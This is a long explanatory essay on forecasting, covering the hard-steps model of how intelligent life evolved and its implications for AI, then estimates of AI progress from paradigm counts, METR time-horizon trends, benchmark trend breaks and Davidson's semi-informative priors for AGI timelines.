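Only planets where all the steps happen before T have anyone to look back on them. Dividing by the same expression with T in place of t gives the probability for those planets:

P(all n steps by t, given all by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The rates cancel, so the average date of the last step is ∫ t × n tⁿ⁻¹/Tⁿ dt, taken from 0 to T, which equals nT/(n+1). This leaves an average of T/(n+1) before the window closes. The other gaps also average T/(n+1), because the steps fall like n points dropped at random on a line, which cut it into n+1 pieces that by symmetry have the same average length.

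The dates of hard steps can help us estimate how many there were, but not how hard they were, because hard steps tend to take similar times when all of them are completed within a limited period. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote an example from Robin Hanson in which someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about people who succeed. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, they take about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The last three times are similar, although the fifth lock is a hundred times harder than the third. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

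Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953, as *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes. A cell becomes cancerous only after several unlikely mutations, so the risk rises as a power of age, and researchers sometimes use the exponent to infer the number of mutations. They can test the formula on many patients, but we know of only one inhabited planet.

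### From the time left to the number of steps

If humans appeared at the average date for the last step, then t = nT/(n+1), which rearranges to

n = t/(T − t)

The number of hard steps is the time already used divided by the time left. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so the estimate depends on when the window closes:

| What closes the window | Time left, billions of years | Hard steps |
|---|---|---|
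| The Sun runs out of hydrogen | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| The biosphere ends, late estimate | 1.5 | 3 |
| The biosphere ends, middle estimate | 1 | 4.5 |
| The biosphere ends, early estimate | 0.5 | 9 |

Carter originally based the estimate on the Sun's whole life and concluded that there had been one or two hard steps. Climate models later showed that the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable long before it runs out of fuel, and Carter raised the estimate to between four and eight. Kipping's two dates for the end of plant life, 0.9 and 1.8 billion years from now, give estimates of 5 and 2.5 steps.

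Even if we knew exactly when the window closes, we could infer little about n from a single planet, because the last step can easily come earlier or later than average. Waltham (2017), in *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability*, assumed that intelligence appeared 4 billion years into a 5-billion-year window. With n steps, the chance that it appears at least that early is 0.8ⁿ, which stays above 2.5% up to n = 16. Waltham's 95% range is therefore 1 to 16. Treating the origin of life as the first hard step, and dating it to 3.7 billion years ago, narrows the range to 1 to 12, with the best fit at 3 to 6.

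The estimate also depends on when the window opened. Large animals need oxygen, which was scarce until roughly the last billion years. If the window opened only when oxygen became plentiful, the time used is about the same as the time left, and n falls to about 1. Carter kept the longer window by treating the rise of oxygen as part of evolution, since living things produced it. Whether the estimate is one hard step or five thus depends on whether the rise of oxygen counts as part of evolution or as a condition for it.

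### Which steps to count

Another approach is to search the history of life for changes that might have been hard. Many people started from a list that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up in 1995 for a different purpose. Their eight "major transitions" are changes in how living things store and pass on information. They include the origins of chromosomes, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), multicellular life and human language.

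Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, call it a category error to use this as a list of hard steps. The list includes animal societies outside human ancestry and omits oxygen-producing photosynthesis, without which humans would not exist. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, objects that several of the transitions came before the first bacteria, too close together to fit the model. The strength of this objection depends on when life began. With eight hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, the chance that three or more fall within the first 0.7 billion years is 7%, but the chance for the first 0.2 billion years is 0.2%.

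The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed stricter tests in 1986. A hard step must have happened only once, intelligent life must depend on it, and it must involve many genes, so that it could hardly have evolved elsewhere and then vanished without trace. Later lists still differ:

| List | Steps | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1983 | Genetic code, human brain | 2 |
| Barrow and Tipler, 1986 | Life, photosynthesis, eukaryotes, the forerunner of the eye, the internal skeleton and others | 10 |
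| Carter, 2007 | Life, cyanobacteria, eukaryotes, sex, animals, civilisation | 6 |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 2021 | Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 4 |
| Mills and colleagues, as candidates to examine | Life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals, *Homo sapiens* | 5 |

Others have estimated the number of steps mainly from the timing. Watson's best guess, in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, was four, and Hanson thinks three to nine fit reasonably well.

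Supporters of the model often point out that the candidate steps are evenly spaced. On the list that Mills and colleagues examine, the gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. This is more regular than the model would usually produce, because hard steps are evenly spaced only on average and fall at random in any one history. The longest of four random gaps would be at most three times the shortest about 10% of the time, and at most twice the shortest about 3% of the time.

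The steps may look evenly spaced because of how people choose them. Hanson and Watson both made roughly even spacing a condition for counting as a hard step, so a list that meets the condition can't also be evidence that hard steps are evenly spaced. Uncertain dates leave more room for choice. Carter's list has gaps of 0.6 to 1.3 billion years if eukaryotes appeared 2.5 billion years ago. If they appeared 1.8 billion years ago, the date by which Carter considers them certain to have existed, the longest gap is 1.7 billion years and the other three are 0.6 billion.

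### How improbable the steps were

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues chose the steps and estimated how long each would take on average, whereas Carter had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. They gave equal prior weight to every tenfold range of waiting times from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years (about the time a bacterium takes to divide) to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated this prior with the dates of the steps, using the same kind of correction for selection that Spiegel and Turner made.

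In the main example, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for a total of 5.2 billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion years ago, sex 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence about now. The table shows the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of completing all the steps, before and after using these dates.

| Steps included | Chance above 1% | Chance above 1 in 10¹² | Chance above 1 in 10²⁴ |
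|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| The same, with eukaryotes | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
| The same, with eukaryotes and sex | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

They assume roughly 10¹² stars in our galaxy and 10²⁴ in the observable universe. Counting all four steps, they are therefore almost sure that intelligent life is rare, and think it quite likely that we are alone.

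The dates are strong evidence against fast steps, since a step that usually takes a million years would hardly ever take a billion. But, as with the origin of life, we can't use them to tell a very slow step from a far slower one, so the estimate of how rare intelligent life is depends on the upper limit of the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call their limit arbitrary. In the three-step case, they would have to lower it to about 6 billion years to give even odds that the chance of intelligence exceeds 10%. They consider a limit that low unrealistic because a step might require a rare combination of parts. If it needs N two-way choices to all come out right by luck, the rate falls as 2^(−N), and nobody knows how large N might be.

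They also assume that each step could have happened at any time after the previous one. To test this, they tried a version in which land vertebrates could not appear until oxygen rose 0.8 billion years ago, and intelligence could not appear until there were land vertebrates. This made short waits more plausible, but chances below 1 in 10¹² still received more than 60% of the probability. Accepting the self-indication assumption would overturn the result, as it does for the origin of life.

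Finding that a step happened twice would change the estimate more than any new date would. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that it can't be extraordinarily hard. Much of the case for hard steps depends on whether the other candidates happened only once.

### Why a change might appear only once

In a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They don't claim to have refuted Carter's model, but they offer other reasons why a change might appear to have happened only once.

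Some lineages that made the same change may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Plants and algae inherited the organelles they use for photosynthesis from an ancestor that absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated that event as unique. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had absorbed a different bacterium about 100 million years ago, which also became something close to an organelle. Scientists know of three such species of *Paulinella* and more than 500,000 species of land plant. If those three had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the change had happened twice.

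The first species to make a change may also prevent others from repeating it. Early cyanobacteria could have outcompeted any other microbe beginning to produce oxygen. Their oxygen then destroyed the conditions in which life had started, making it hard for life to start again. Humans may have done something similar by driving other intelligent hominins to extinction.

Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to slow changes in the environment. Judging by the highest-altitude settlements, people need air with at least 53% of today's oxygen. Earth's atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the planet's history so far. On this view, humans appeared fairly soon after the environment could support them.

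The idea that each step had to wait for suitable conditions works better for humans than for some of the earlier steps. Eukaryotes need so little oxygen that the atmosphere probably had enough by 2.2 billion years ago, more than half a billion years before the oldest fossils that look like them. For animals, geologists disagree about whether oxygen was the obstacle. Mills and colleagues suggest that nutrients, temperature and other conditions also mattered, but nobody has yet worked out when each became suitable. The explanation also requires that oxygen was likely to rise. If its rise depended on unlikely geological events, there is still a hard step, but a geological one.

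### Hanson's reply

Hanson's *Life Without Hard Steps?* accepts that any one of the changes might have waited for the right environment. Its main objection is that such waiting does not explain why the gaps between changes are similar in length to one another and to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce both similarities, whereas a series of environmental delays would do so only by coincidence.

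We can roughly estimate how strongly the second coincidence supports hard steps. Suppose the time left could have been anything from 10 million to 10 billion years, with each tenfold range equally likely. It would then have a 15% chance of falling between the shortest and longest gaps, about 0.5 and 1.4 billion years. Hard steps don't guarantee such a match, but even if they did, it would favour them by less than 7 to 1. That is some evidence, but not enough to settle the question for anyone with a strong opinion about the biology.

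Hanson also asks why we see no other civilisations. If technology regularly develops on Earth-like planets, something must almost always stop it from spreading between the stars. Mills and colleagues mention possibilities such as nuclear war or an older species that suppresses newcomers, but don't argue for any of them. They also report that most people who search for signals from other civilisations aren't puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the sky.

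Watson takes a middle position, in which a few biological changes were improbable but the planet responded to them slowly. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis existed about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the atmosphere, and eukaryotes existed for more than a billion years before large animals. Fixed delays like these take time but don't depend on luck, so we can subtract them before estimating the number of hard steps. Subtracting 1.5 billion years from Earth's 4.5 billion leaves 3 billion, and dividing by the 1 billion years still to come gives three hard steps. Watson's own calculation gives two or three.

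### Looking for the answer on other planets

Telescopes may eventually help decide between these views by showing what the atmospheres of Earth-like planets contain. If the origin of life was a hard step, signs of life should be rare. If life starts easily but rarely evolves oxygen-producing photosynthesis, many planets should have atmospheres like the early Earth's, and few or none should have much oxygen. Watson expects this second result. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen to be common on older planets, along with signs of technology on those old enough. But a lack of oxygen would not show whether biology or geology was the obstacle.

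Small, dim stars called red dwarfs offer another test of the hard-steps model. They can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. The chance of completing n hard steps is proportional to the available time raised to the power n, so a planet that stayed habitable for all that time would be 40,000 times as likely as Earth to complete two steps, and 1.6 billion times as likely to complete four. Red dwarfs are also the most common stars, so if their planets were as suitable as ours, we should expect to live near one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes those planets hostile to complex life. Finding that the planets are suitable for it would be strong evidence against the model.

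### What evolution implies about building AI

Several writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, have argued that because a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers who are deliberately aiming for it should be able to build AI that matches it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution might have produced intelligence on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the inhabitants of that planet would still find that it had evolved there. The argument therefore needs other evidence that intelligence was not too hard to evolve.

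Shulman and Bostrom also considered whether engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵. Simulating each with 1,000 operations per second, and fitting a billion years of evolution into one year, would take 10³⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. If computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, the recent pace they cite, closing that gap would take about 140 years. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's inefficiency, but they could not say how much. The AI systems behind the mathematical proofs of 2026 were built without repeating a billion years of evolution, and they are more direct evidence of what engineers can build.

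The best biological evidence comes from animals outside our line of descent, because our existence does not guarantee that they would be clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not especially hard. But the shared ancestor may already have had some rare feature that made this possible, and an octopus's brain may work in a way that could never evolve into something like ours.

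Shulman and Bostrom use the hard-steps model to infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and human intelligence was the last, the chance that any of the other four also fell in that period is about 0.5%. The chance rises to 41% for the 560 million years since our common ancestor with octopuses, so the timing is much weaker evidence about the evolution of brains in general.

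The limit also applies only to the number of steps, so one recent hard step could have been as improbable as all the others together and the dates would look the same. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve, and that it gives perhaps moderate support to the argument for AI.

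## Counting paradigms and changes of pace in AI

AI research now has enough landmarks of its own for people to count them, instead of borrowing cases from biology or economic history. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who think human-level AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm, meaning a different basic approach from today's large language models. Alexander estimates the wait for such a paradigm from the age of earlier ones, and lists six:

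- 1950s: neural networks, which loosely imitate brain cells
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with its cells arranged in layers
- 2010: modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers
- 2017: the transformer, the network design behind large language models
- 2022: training on human feedback, which produced useful chatbots
- 2024: test-time compute, which lets a model reason at length before answering

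Sceptics disagree about how big an advance human-level AI still needs. Alexander reads the AI researcher Yann LeCun as expecting the first human-level AI to use deep learning but not language models, which would take an advance about as big as the transformer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else, which may take a bigger advance. In 2026 the transformer was nine years old and deep learning was sixteen. Under Lindy's law, the median wait equals the time already elapsed, so the median wait from 2026 is nine years for an advance as big as the transformer and sixteen years for one as big as deep learning.

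The same rule gives an event a 25% chance of arriving within a third of the time already elapsed, which is three years for the first and a little over five for the second. Alexander argues that even someone who insists on a new paradigm should therefore give it a 25% chance within three to five years, about as long as people who trust language models expect to wait anyway. But the rule also gives a 25% chance of a wait longer than 27 years in the first case and 48 in the second, and a sceptic could cite those figures with as much justification.

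### One gap or the whole list

Each of Alexander's figures uses only the gap from one landmark to the present. If landmarks arrive at a constant rate, the earlier gaps between landmarks are also evidence about that rate. The table compares Lindy's law with the rule for anchored windows, which counts every landmark since the window opened and includes a virtual success. The first landmark is dated to 1955.

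| Window opens | Landmarks since then | Median wait by Lindy's law, years | Median wait counting them all, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 2 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 2017 | 3 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 2010 | 4 | 16 | 3.0 |
| 1967 | 5 | 59 | 8.8 |
| 1955 | 6 | 71 | 8.7 |

The whole list gives a median wait of about nine years, the same as the transformer alone, but this is a coincidence. The whole list includes the advances of 2022 and 2024, so its median is the wait for the next landmark of any size, whereas Alexander is asking about one as big as the transformer.

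For that forecast we can drop the two latest entries and keep the other four, assuming that the older ones were at least as big. Four landmarks in 71 years give a median wait of 13 years and a 25% chance within 5.3 years. For an advance as big as deep learning, there are three landmarks, which give a median wait of 18 years and a 25% chance within 7 years. Alexander's three to five years becomes five to seven, which is later but still not the vague distant future he was arguing against.

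The likelihood for four landmarks is λ³e^(−71λ), with one factor of λ for each landmark after the first. The likelihood for the latest gap alone is e^(−9λ), which lacks those factors and so is evidence against high rates but not against low ones. The 90% range for the wait is therefore six months to 171 years with one gap, and 11 months to 79 years with all four landmarks.

Discarding the older gaps is defensible if the rate has changed. The six-entry list has a gap of 43 years, from 1967 to 2010, which is 61% of the 71-year window. If five landmarks fell at random in that window, a gap that long would appear only about 6% of the time. This suggests that the rate has changed but doesn't prove it. AI also had far fewer researchers and far slower computers in the 1970s, which makes a change more plausible. Someone who thinks the transformer started a new era, and who wants to forecast another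 advance of the same size, can reasonably start in 2017 and use Lindy's law, but they need a reason for choosing that date other than the count itself.

### What belongs on the list

The gap may also look long because the list is incomplete. Back-propagation, the standard way to train a network with several layers, became widely known in 1986. Long short-term memory, a network design that dominated language processing before the transformer, dates from 1997. If both count as large, the median wait for another large advance falls from 13 years to 8.7, and the 25% point falls from 5.3 years to 3.5, close to Alexander's figure.

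Alexander describes the list as an evolutionary tree, and it contains only ancestors of today's language models. It omits approaches that once looked like the future of AI and then died out, such as the hand-written rules of expert systems. This omission matters because the sceptics are waiting for a paradigm that leads to human-level AI, and not every new paradigm will. If only half of new paradigms do, the chance of such a paradigm within three years drops from 25% to 14%.

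The most recent entries on the list are uncertain too. Few people in 2018 would have ranked the transformer with deep learning, and five years passed between its invention and ChatGPT. The next paradigm may already exist in a paper that nobody has tried at scale. Alexander half expects this, and predicts that if scaling stalls, laboratories will spend a few months trying out proposals they already have. He attributes most of the five-year delay to building up computing power, which the laboratories now have. If the next paradigm still needed five years, the 25% date for its full effect would move from 2029 to 2034.

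### More researchers and harder ideas

Alexander argues that the time between advances usually stays roughly constant because, although researchers find the easy ideas first, fields also gain researchers. Since the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI will soon contribute to the research, he treats Lindy's law as a "useful upper bound" on the wait for the next advance.

The gaps between entries in his own list are 12, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, so they aren't constant. However, the recent entries may be smaller advances, and people remember recent advances better.

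The effect of the extra researchers depends on whether the chance of producing a paradigm per researcher-year stays constant. If it does, and the number of researchers doubles every five years, the median wait for another transformer falls from nine years to 3.9, and the 25% point falls from three years to 1.5. If each doubling of researchers also halves that chance, the two effects cancel and the median stays at nine years. Lindy's law therefore gives an upper bound on the wait only if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

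Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that AI lets Anthropic's researchers work as though each had ten times as many hours in the day. Experiments also need computing power, so in Cotra's simple model research speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour, or 3.2 times. If the whole field sped up that much, and paradigms came from the same kind of work as smaller improvements, the median wait would be 2.8 years. Both conditions are doubtful, the first because the estimate covers only one company.

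Another of Alexander's arguments is hard to reconcile with the calculation. He says that laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. If so, the lack of a new paradigm since 2017 is weak evidence of how hard one is to find, because few people with large budgets were looking. The rate of new paradigms would also jump when scaling stopped working, which a constant-rate model rules out.

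### How fast is the METR trend?

In a measured trend, a regime change is a lasting change of slope, so counting regime changes doesn't require judging which inventions mattered. The most cited series comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then finds a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

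METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and estimated the doubling time from several start dates:

| Models included | Doubling time with 170 tasks, days | Doubling time with 228 tasks, days |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the doubling time on the new tasks. For the later start dates, switching from the old tasks to the new ones shortens the doubling time by about a fifth, because the switch lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time measured from 2019 barely changes with the switch, partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models and kept their earlier scores.

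A single trend line fitted from 2019 cannot show a break. A line fitted from 2024 is steep partly because people chose that start date after noticing that the trend had steepened. Separate estimates for each year suggest a gradual change. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

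Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* described a change in 2024 from threefold to tenfold annual growth in time horizons. The post forecast that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The slower pace had not returned by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year.

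Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the speed of METR's time horizon trend less than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

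### How many breaks?

Epoch AI, the research group that published Sevilla and Erdil's rule, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. But the method looks for only one break, so it can't show whether there were two or whether the line was curving all along. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges this simplification and notes that real accelerations might be more continuous.

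Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. For each measure, the researchers fitted every curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This tests how well each curve forecasts, so a flexible curve doesn't score better just because it fits past data closely.

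On three of the measures (the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests), two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which use the test-time compute on Alexander's list. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, some smooth curves fit individual measures nearly as well, including a hyperbola in some cases. As with economic growth, the choice of curve matters because a hyperbola keeps accelerating with no further event.

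The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, had no break. Models get five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them for. Only about a year of the data comes from before the reasoning models. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into task lengths and finds that these doubled every 4.8 months from 2023 to 2026. A forecaster with only this series would have seen fast progress but no regime change.

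A break in a trend can also come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI has units of equal size. If that is right, a trend that is straight on one scale can be bent on another, and the number of breaks counted depends partly on the scale.

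Fithian's result doesn't account for the acceleration in METR's series, because correcting for difficulty would make the later progress look even faster. By METR's estimates, horizons rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 5.7 months, mostly on the easier part of the scale. They then rose to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months on the harder part.

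There may have been a second break in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal evidence to examine progress at Anthropic, which keeps its own version of Epoch's index. By Cotra's account of the assessment, capabilities advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's help with research is probably the main reason the pace has stayed high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range for this speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

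The size of this second break depends heavily on its date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that if the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic's index grew 1.86 times as fast afterwards. If it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the index grew 4.28 times as fast. With the later date, the faster trend covers only two months of progress and ends at a single exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview.

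| Series | Breaks | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizons, one line since 2019 | 0 | none |
| METR horizons, one break allowed | 1 | October 2024 |
| Epoch's index, one break allowed | 1 | April 2024 |
| WeirdML | 0 | none |
| Anthropic's internal index | 1 | late 2025 or early 2026 |

All of these come from tests, and work inside companies may follow a different course. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies observed. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but a forecaster who uses METR's tests may count a break that has not yet appeared in research in practice.

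### Will the trend end soon?

People who doubt that AI will keep improving often point out that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from 2026, Alexander agrees but asks why AI progress should level off now. He argues that Lindy's law should be the default if we know nothing about the process. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and gives it a 2/(7+2), or 22%, chance of ending within two years.

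Alexander's own rule, though, implies that we should count from the last change in the trend. If that came in 2024, the chance of another change within two years is 2/(2+2), or 50%. The table gives the result for each way of counting, with time measured in whole years up to 2026. Its last column also gives an estimate of the chance that the next change is a slowdown, found by applying the rule of succession to the direction of past changes, all of which were accelerations.

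| Changes counted since 2019 | Window opens | Chance of a change within two years | Chance that it comes and is a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2019 | 22% | 11% |
| 2024 | 2019 | 40% | 13% |
| 2024 and 2025 | 2019 | 53% | 13% |
| Two, but only the latest gap used | 2025 | 67% | 17% |

The chance of some change triples between the first row and the last, while the chance of a slowdown stays between 11% and 17%. Each extra acceleration counted raises the estimated frequency of changes but lowers the share that are slowdowns, and the two effects nearly cancel. The chance of a slowdown is a more useful answer to the sigmoid argument than the 22%, because people use that argument to predict slower progress. It still doesn't account for anything we know about the limits on data, chips or electricity.

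Alexander also collects cases in which forecasters predicted too early that a trend would flatten. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters did the same for solar power growth. In his leading example, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's series early in 2026 and predicted that growth would probably slow. The next model released was well above their curve.

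Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail. His essay also includes a counterexample, the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

There is a mathematical reason to distrust the ceiling of a curve fitted this early. A logistic curve, the usual sigmoid, has the form

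h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and m the date at which h reaches half of K. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, leaving h ≈ K e^(−rm) e^(rt). The data then determine r and the product K e^(−rm), but not K and m separately. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a ceiling ten times as high with a midpoint a year later fits the early data equally well.

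A logistic curve falls below its early exponential by the fraction h/K, where h is the current time horizon and K is the ceiling, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is only 10% lower. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect that difference. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings in logistic fits. A forecaster who expects a slowdown needs evidence about its cause, because the curve will hardly show the slowdown in advance.

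### Forecasts that split the difference

The writer Benjamin Todd had to decide in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that AI stayed on the new one. He scored forecasts that he had made in August 2025 for a panel of experts, professional forecasters and members of the public:

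| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Todd's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% reliability | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel. On the third question, most forecasters expected three hours, which AI reached in April. The larger misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Revenue was the one area where he may have been too optimistic.

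Splitting the difference was reasonable on the evidence available in early 2025. A year after a break, a horizon that doubles every 109 days is only 2.8 times as long as one that doubles every 196 days. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone was wider than that, running from 32 to 106 minutes, a factor of 3.3. Forecasters had less than a year of data since Epoch's break in April 2024, so they could easily have mistaken a few good models for a new trend, or a new trend for a few good models. Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

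Cotra made a similar choice in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours. Extrapolating a year ahead from Opus 4.5 gives 19 hours using the doubling time since 2019 and 92 hours using the doubling time since 2024. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, a little above the older trend. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had warned that its tasks were unreliable above 16 hours, and it then replaced them. On the new, harder tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, close to Cotra's January forecast.

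## Forecasting human-level AI from decades without it

Nobody has yet built human-level AI, so a forecaster who counts its past arrivals gets zero. The most thorough forecast from a count of zero is *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

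Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College started AI as a field. Once a year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have built AGI. Davidson's central answer is that in 2021 this person should have given an 8% probability to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. Other inputs he finds plausible give probabilities from 1% to 18%.

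### Why Laplace's rule starts too high

By the end of 2020, the field had gone 64 years without achieving AGI. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 65/81 chance that the next 16 years will also pass without it, and so about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. It doesn't account for the fact that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so fast. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it hasn't come yet. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for one more month, ignoring the common knowledge that most buildings last far longer.

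### Four inputs

Davidson keeps the method but treats four of its assumptions as inputs to be chosen:

- the start date, before which failure says little about the chance of success afterwards;
- the definition of a trial, which fixes the unit of exposure;
- the first-trial probability, written here as 1/N;
- the number of virtual successes, v, which controls how fast failures lower the estimate.

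Laplace's rule sets N to 2 and v to 1. In general, the prior is a beta distribution worth v imaginary successes in vN imaginary trials. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is v/(vN + n), or 1/(N + n/v). With one virtual success this is 1/(N+n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

1 − (N+n−1)/(N+n) × (N+n)/(N+n+1) × … × (N+n+m−2)/(N+n+m−1) = m/(N+n+m−1)

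because the intermediate factors cancel. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%, for the 16 years to 2036. Before any failures, it puts the median wait at 299 years.

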